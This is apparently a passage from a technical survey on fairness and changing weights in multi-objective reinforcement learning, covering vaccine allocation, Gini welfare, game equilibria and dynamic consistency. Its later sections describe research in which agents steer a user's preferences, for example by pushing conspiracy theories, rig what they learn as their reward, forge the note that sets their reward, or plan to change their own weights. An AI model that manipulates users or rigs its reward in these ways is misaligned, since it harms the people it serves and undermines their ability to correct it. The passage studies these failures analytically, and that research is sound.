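ESR depends only on the totals at the end of a run. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that judging fairness only at the end of a run can be too late. In their example, two countries each need 40,000 doses of vaccine, and 20,000 doses are available each month. One plan supplies country A for two months and then country B for two months. The other gives each country 10,000 doses every month. The final totals are equal, but under the first plan people in B wait two months for any protection. COVAX, the international programme for COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

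Alamdari and colleagues therefore let the designer choose how to combine fairness assessments and when to make them: at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses. Suppose the designer takes the smaller of the two countries' running totals at the end of each month, in thousands, and adds up these monthly figures. The plan that supplies A first scores 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, and the even plan scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. Sending the whole shipment to A and B in alternate months scores 80. RSR would give alternation a score of 0, because it evaluates each month's delivery separately and one country gets nothing each month.

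A single score per month does not record which country was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues suggest another measure, which adds up each country's monthly lead or shortfall relative to the average, so that an early lead can cancel a later shortfall. With shipments in the order A, B, A, B, country A is 10,000 doses ahead of the average after the first and third months and level after the others, for a total of 20,000. With the order A, B, B, A, its lead in the first month cancels its shortfall in the third, for a total of zero. The earlier measure scores both orders at 80.

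An agent has to remember past allocations to be fair in this way. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough only if each person's standing has finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine can compute it from the history. An unlimited count of doses doesn't meet these conditions, but in practice runs end before the count becomes a problem.

The FairQCM algorithm speeds up learning with such a memory. For example, a shop might bake one doughnut per step and give it to one of five customers, who are at the counter only some of the time. If the agent serves a customer who has already received three doughnuts, the algorithm also works out what would have happened if that customer had received none, or ten. It can do this without further experience because the number of doughnuts each customer has received affects the fairness score but not who is at the counter. The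 agent then learns from both the real step and the imagined ones.

In simulations of the shop, the agent's reward was the sum of the logarithms of one plus each customer's count, or 0 if it gave the doughnut to someone absent. FairQCM achieved higher scores over 100 steps than agents that learned only from real steps, including one with a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending task, where a bank had to give two groups similar numbers of loans and make a profit of at least 10%. All the methods reached the profit target. These tests compare ways of learning to meet a given standard of fairness, so they don't help a designer choose the standard.

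### Weights that depend on who is worst off

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use generalised Gini welfare. One sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and computes

$$\phi(\mathbf x) = \sum_i w_i\, x_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest payoff. The weights belong to ranks rather than people, so a person's weight changes when someone overtakes them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (9, 1) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 and (4, 4) scores 4. The coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 2.6 under ESR and 5 under SER, so Gini welfare leads to the same disagreement as logarithms.

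Siddique and colleagues say that they maximise the Gini welfare of expected returns, which is SER. Yet their argument for giving the agent a memory is about a single run. They argue that an agent that has already collected (10, 0) should choose (0, 10) over (5, 5) to even out the run's totals, which is ESR reasoning. Under SER with discounting, memory brings no advantage if the agent may randomise, because for every policy with memory, some randomised policy without memory has the same expected return vector. Their formal results are consistent with this, since they show only that the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best without.

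They also state that there are always some fixed weights that lead to a policy with the highest Gini welfare. This is true only if the agent may randomise. Among the three single actions, the middle one has the highest Gini welfare, but no fixed weights lead the agent to choose it.

Their experiments covered wildlife conservation, collecting resources on a grid and online advertising for seven products, with five random seeds. All three versions of their algorithm scored higher on Gini welfare than three existing methods, and the version with both memory and randomness scored highest. Some advantage was to be expected, because the existing methods were not designed to optimize Gini welfare. The conservation task, protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, illustrates a danger of SER. If the otters died out in half the runs and the abalone in the other half, the averages would look balanced.

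### When each stakeholder has an agent

If each stakeholder has their own agent instead of sharing one decision-maker, the choice between ESR and SER also affects whether the agents can reach a stable arrangement. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, study Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Under ESR, each outcome has a fixed utility for each player, so the game is an ordinary one. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if players may randomise, but under SER there may be none.

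The example starts from a shared payoff of (4, 0), and each of two players moves 0, 1 or 2 units from the first objective to the second. Player 1 likes imbalance and has the utility function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Player 2 likes balance and has the utility function $x_1x_2$. Under ESR, the players are in equilibrium when player 2 moves one unit and player 1 moves either none or two with equal probability. The outcome is then always (3, 1) or (1, 3), and both give player 1 a utility of 10 and player 2 a utility of 3.

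Under SER, the same strategies have an average payoff of (2, 2), worth only 8 to player 1, who can get 10 by never moving anything. Player 2 would respond by moving two units to restore the balance, and player 1 would then move two units as well, for a payoff of (0, 4). There is no equilibrium, because player 1 prefers extreme payoffs and can always upset a balanced average, while player 2 can always restore it. If all the utility functions are concave, as those that express a concern for fairness usually are, an equilibrium exists under SER too.

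Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that a mediator who recommends actions could stabilise the game. The mediator always tells player 2 to move one unit, and tells player 1 to move zero units 75% of the time and two units otherwise. Player 2's average payoff is (2.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 3.75. Always making a different move would not raise that utility, but tossing a coin between moving one unit and moving two would raise it to 4, with an average payoff of (2, 2). The recommendation is therefore stable only if player 2 cannot randomise.

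### A work schedule that sacrifices one person

In the simulation of toxic work by Mertens and colleagues, ESR kept all three workers near the monthly limit of 400 units, while SER protected the two more skilled workers and let the third go far over it. The paper's own figures suggest that ESR is not fairer, despite this apparent advantage.

Apart from random variation, a worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill. The skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10, which add up to 105. If all three workers receive the same average dose d, then

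$$\frac{d}{0.25} + \frac{d}{0.4} + \frac{d}{0.8} = 105$$

so d is about 13.5 a day, or 406 a month. No schedule can keep everyone below 400.

The utility function gives each worker a score near 1 for a low dose, ½ at 400 and near 0 far above that, then adds up the scores. With equal doses, each worker scores 0.47, for a total of 1.40. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, the most skilled does the middle task and the other does the mildest, their monthly doses are 1,680, 188 and 120, and the total is 1.98. The random variation in doses is too small to reverse this order, so the schedule that sacrifices the least skilled worker should also score higher under ESR. The even schedule probably reflects what EUPG learned with three random seeds rather than the optimum under ESR.

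The sacrifice happens because the workers' S-shaped scores are added together. Once a worker is far above the limit, further exposure barely lowers the total. Multiplying the three workers' scores would prevent this, because one score near 0 would bring the product close to 0. Mertens and colleagues do multiply scores in an experiment that combines the daily, monthly and long-run criteria, but they multiply across timescales and still add across workers. The resulting policy gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than SER did. The arithmetic supports their conclusion that the firm needs more employees or better protection.

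### What would settle the choice

A designer should first ask how often the same people will be affected. If Ann and Bob face the three actions every day, the agent can alternate between the outer two, so that each person averages 5 a day without a lottery. ESR also favours alternating if two days count as one run, since totals of (10, 10) are better than (8, 8). The designer should therefore match the length of a run to the period over which people can make up for a bad day. Where waiting does harm, as with vaccines, the agent also needs fairness checks during the run.

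Stakeholders can't take turns if the decision is made only once, as with a patient's treatment, or if each run affects different people. In their work on deep Q-learning, Chouaki and colleagues mention the world's response to climate change as another decision with a single run.

In such cases, the designer can ask Ann and Bob whether they would accept an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of a sure 4. If both refuse, ESR with their own utility functions gives them what they want. If both accept, SER fits better unless the designer has a reason to overrule them, for example that the loser could not live on 1, or that the people affected are children who cannot consent. For an indivisible prize, ESR does not penalise a lottery, so the agent can toss a coin and satisfy Diamond as well.

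These questions assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that one can then accept both ex ante and ex post criteria by using a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem allows. When people form their own probabilities, the two criteria conflict even for someone with no concern for equality, as in the bets between principals.

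## Whether the agent keeps to its plan and who can shift the weights

For Ann and Bob, SER recommends a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). An agent that reapplies SER after the coin lands will prefer to toss it again. Weights that change can undo a plan in this way, and can also give the agent, or the people it serves, a reason to interfere with the weights.

### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin has come up heads, which points to (9, 1), but the agent has not acted yet. With the sum of logarithms as utility, (9, 1) scores log 9 and another toss scores log 25, so the agent tosses again. Because it faces the same choice after every toss, it never acts, and Ann and Bob get nothing. This happens even if each toss takes one step and γ = 0.9, because another toss still gives each person an expected 4.5, which scores about log 20, well above log 9.

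Economists have long debated this puzzle, and a standard reference is *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2025) describes several ways an agent can handle a plan that it will later want to abandon. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at the moment, so it keeps tossing. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices. If it may toss at most ten times and must then pick a definite action, it knows that after the last toss it would pick the middle action, the best of the three single actions. Tossing would therefore lead to (4, 4) anyway, so it may as well take the middle action immediately, as ESR recommends. A resolute agent obeys the first toss because that was the plan.

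Machina's own answer gives the agent a reason to be resolute. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, he derives the agent's later preferences from its original ones by taking account of the risks already borne. For SER, this means that the outcome of tails stays in the average after the coin has come up heads:

| Choice after heads | Average over heads and tails | Product |
|---|---|---|
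| Follow the coin | ½(9, 1) + ½(1, 9) = (5, 5) | 25 |
| Toss again | ½(5, 5) + ½(1, 9) = (3, 7) | 21 |
| Take the middle action | ½(4, 4) + ½(1, 9) = (2.5, 6.5) | 16.25 |

The agent now follows the coin. (If it planned to toss again after tails as well, the average would return to (5, 5), but the second toss would gain nothing.)

Bradley and Stefánsson defend this on moral grounds. An agent that tossed again only after heads would give Ann a one-quarter chance of the larger share and Bob three-quarters. They argue that a chance of getting a good can be valuable in itself, so breaking the plan takes away a benefit that Ann received when the coin was tossed. They consider this compatible with another explanation, that the winner now has a right to the prize. Someone who values only outcomes can accept neither explanation, and has no reason to want the first toss either. Trautmann and Wakker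 (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, likewise trace the inconsistency to cases where the fairness of the process differs from the fairness of the outcome.

If a learned policy picks its last action at random, the agent has no later decision at which to change its plan. It can depart from its plan if it randomises early, for example by choosing one of two corridors, and recalculates its weights halfway along.

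### Which agents keep to their plans

Whether an agent can be dynamically consistent depends on what changes its weights and what it remembers.

| What changes the weights | What the agent must remember | Does it keep to its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Accrued rewards (ESR) | The accrued reward and, in runs of fixed length, the time | Yes |
| Averages over runs (SER) | What would have happened if chance had gone differently | Only with this memory |
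| Accuracy of predictions | The probability each party gave to the observations | Yes |
| Discount rates | The number of steps, or one number per party | Yes |
| Multipliers updated after deployment | The multipliers | No, because it plans as if they were constant |
| A user | The current weights | No |
| The present state | Nothing extra | Yes |

When the weights change because of accrued rewards, predictions or discount rates, the agent keeps to its plan because it maximises one quantity that it adopted at the start. The weights only describe what maximising that quantity requires at a given point. The reason is simpler when the weights depend on the present state, since the weighted sum is then an ordinary Markov reward.

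An agent with user-set weights is designed to abandon earlier plans when the user changes those weights, but users may not always want that. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant that follows the current weights places the order, while one that keeps to the first plan refuses. Pitis's historical discounting is a compromise between the two.

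Frequent changes can also leave a user worse off under every set of weights they have chosen. If two goals lie eight steps away in opposite directions and the user changes which one to pursue every five steps, the agent walks back and forth and reaches neither.

### An agent that moves its own weights

A consistent agent can still plan to change its own weights. Suppose every step gives a reward of (2, 1), except the single step needed to move from state A to state B, which gives none. In A the weights are (0.2, 0.8), so a rewarded step scores 1.2. In B they are (0.8, 0.2), so it scores 1.8. The agent starts in A.

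| Over ten steps | Total rewards | Score by the weights in force | Score by A's weights | Score by B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (20, 10) | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Move to B | (18, 9) | 16.2 | 10.8 | 16.2 |

The agent moves, although this gives it less of both objectives and either set of weights, held fixed, would rank staying above moving. In any run of more than three steps, moving scores higher than staying, but only because it changes the weights used for scoring.

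Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights stand for. If they are the prices of two goods in two towns, a trader who moves to the second town earns more. If the same numbers are instead one person's wishes in two moods, the agent has changed the person's mood and delivered less of everything. Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty in their own examples, where interpreting the same mathematics differently can make an AI system's influence look desirable.

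An ESR agent gains nothing extra by passing through totals where its utility function has a favourable slope, because no matter how its weights shift, the changes in utility at each step still add up to the utility of the whole run.

Lagrange multipliers do not provide this protection if the agent plans across their updates. Suppose a multiplier starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. An agent that exactly meets the requirement in two successive epochs scores 0 on the constraint term. If it falls short by 1 in the first epoch, the multiplier rises to 1.5, and exceeding the requirement by 1 in the second gives a total of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The agent would therefore have a reason to alternate between falling short of the requirement and exceeding it. The monitoring agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues chooses its policy for the current multipliers, so it does not pursue this gain.

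The same applies to networks that take a user's weights as an input. Their training usually assumes that the current weights will last, so it gives them no incentive to change those weights. An agent may learn to steer the weights if it models both how they change over time and how its own actions affect the user's preferences.

### Influencing the user

Carroll and colleagues study this risk with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which the AI system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at 100. If the system adds up his evaluations as he makes them, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by influencing him over any run of three or more steps.

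A more general theorem covers deterministic environments with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system that maximises the person's current evaluations and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward per step afterwards can exceed the best average without the change. The two-state example has the same structure, with averages of 1.8 after the change and 1.2 without it.

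Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later.

One could also judge everything by the person's initial preferences. This works in the two-state example, because moving scores 10.8 and staying scores 12 under A's weights. But it can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, and it does not always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though that life scores −10 per step under his new preferences. Judging everything by his final preferences would be riskier still, because the system could then ignore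 any objection he had before it changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which allows a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. If doing nothing means staying in A, this test rules out the move to B, which is worse than A under both sets of weights. In the conspiracy example, however, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

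### Learning the weights without steering them

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can learn its reward function as it acts, without manipulating what it learns. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but does not alter.

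Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. It does so even though asking her lowers the reward under both reward functions. The two-state agent makes the same kind of sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never acts in a way that is certain to lower its reward under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions always makes the agent do so.

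They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it treated the careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money for an expected reward of 4.9. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, taking the money was worth −0.1.

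An agent can have a reason to influence its reward even when the process that sets it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the arrangement, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

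Weights based on predictions meet the stronger condition within the agent's own model. In Critch's proof, they are the agent's probabilities for the two results of a hidden coin, which has landed before the agent acts. Suppose Alice's weight is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3, with the usual 90/10 beliefs about the cake. The agent expects red with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Alice's weight will rise to about 0.955 after red and fall to about 0.206 after green, and

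$$0.66 \times 0.955 + 0.34 \times 0.206 \approx 0.70$$

so the expected change is zero. The agent still benefits from looking at the cake. At equal weights, looking raises its expected score from 20 to 27, because it can then settle the bet. It just cannot expect to push the weights in a chosen direction. Painting the cake red would not help, since Critch and Russell condition each party's predictions on the agent's actions. If Alice and Bob both know that paint works, both models predict red and the weights stay where they are.

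Unlike the agent, which is neutral, each principal expects the change in weights to favour them. At equal starting weights, Alice expects hers to rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same for his. The principals may also be able to interfere. If Alice secretly dyes the cake red after the agreement, the colour counts as strong evidence against Bob's model, and she gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell leave the case of principals who keep some control over the system to future work.

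For other learning processes, Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what someone *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. They tested this in a version of the grid where each parent's answer was equally likely to be either career, taking the mother's answer as correct. The counterfactual agent walked to the mother and earned 5.0 on average, while the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and earned 2.45.

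This remedy is hard to combine with weights that a user can change at any time. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants users to be able to correct the agent may therefore have to accept that it could gain by influencing their corrections.

### Principals who misreport

A 2018 reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues suggested that settling bets through the weights "eliminates the problem of cheating", because principals want their models to fit the observations. But in the cake example, Alice raises her expected utility from 27 to 29 by claiming to be 50% sure of red when she is 90% sure.

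That result does not depend on the robot having only three options. Suppose it can cut the cake anywhere, utility is logarithmic and Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red. If Alice is honest too, she gets 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one. Her best strategy is to report about a 63% chance of red, which gets her 86% of a red cake and 29% of a green one. By her own beliefs, this is as good as a guaranteed 77% of the cake, compared with 72% if she is honest. The false report gets her much more of a green cake and only slightly less of a red one, because Bob's low reported chance of red gives him little claim to a red cake.

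Having to fit the observations discourages exaggeration more when the agent makes many of them before it acts. Suppose Alice thinks red has a 60% chance on each reading and Bob says 50%. After 100 readings with 60 reds, an honest report multiplies her weight relative to Bob's by about 7.5. If she had claimed 90%, her relative weight would have fallen to less than a trillionth of its starting value. By her own beliefs, an honest report maximises the expected logarithm of her relative weight, so misreporting lowers the rate at which she expects to gain influence. But when the agent makes only one or two observations before deciding, the immediate division of the cake can matter more to her.

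The robot cannot use its observations to check what people say about their needs. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by 20, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. Even when the cake is green and her weight is only 0.1, giving her everything scores 60, cutting the cake scores 58 and giving it all to Bob scores 27. A designer can prevent this by scaling everyone's utilities to the same range, such as 0 to 30.

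A common scale does not help if people can hide what they have already received. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each person has received, and Ann and Bob have received 4 units each. If Ann reports receiving only 1, the agent gives her the next three units.

People can also misstate their patience. In the hotel example, the best joint plan was to expand after two years. If Alice claims a discount factor of 0.9 instead of her real 2/3, the plan changes to expanding immediately. By her real preferences, this raises her value from 9.89 to 11.00, while Bob's falls from 4.22 to 2.00. The agent computes these weights from the reported discount factors alone, so later observations of the hotel would not correct them.
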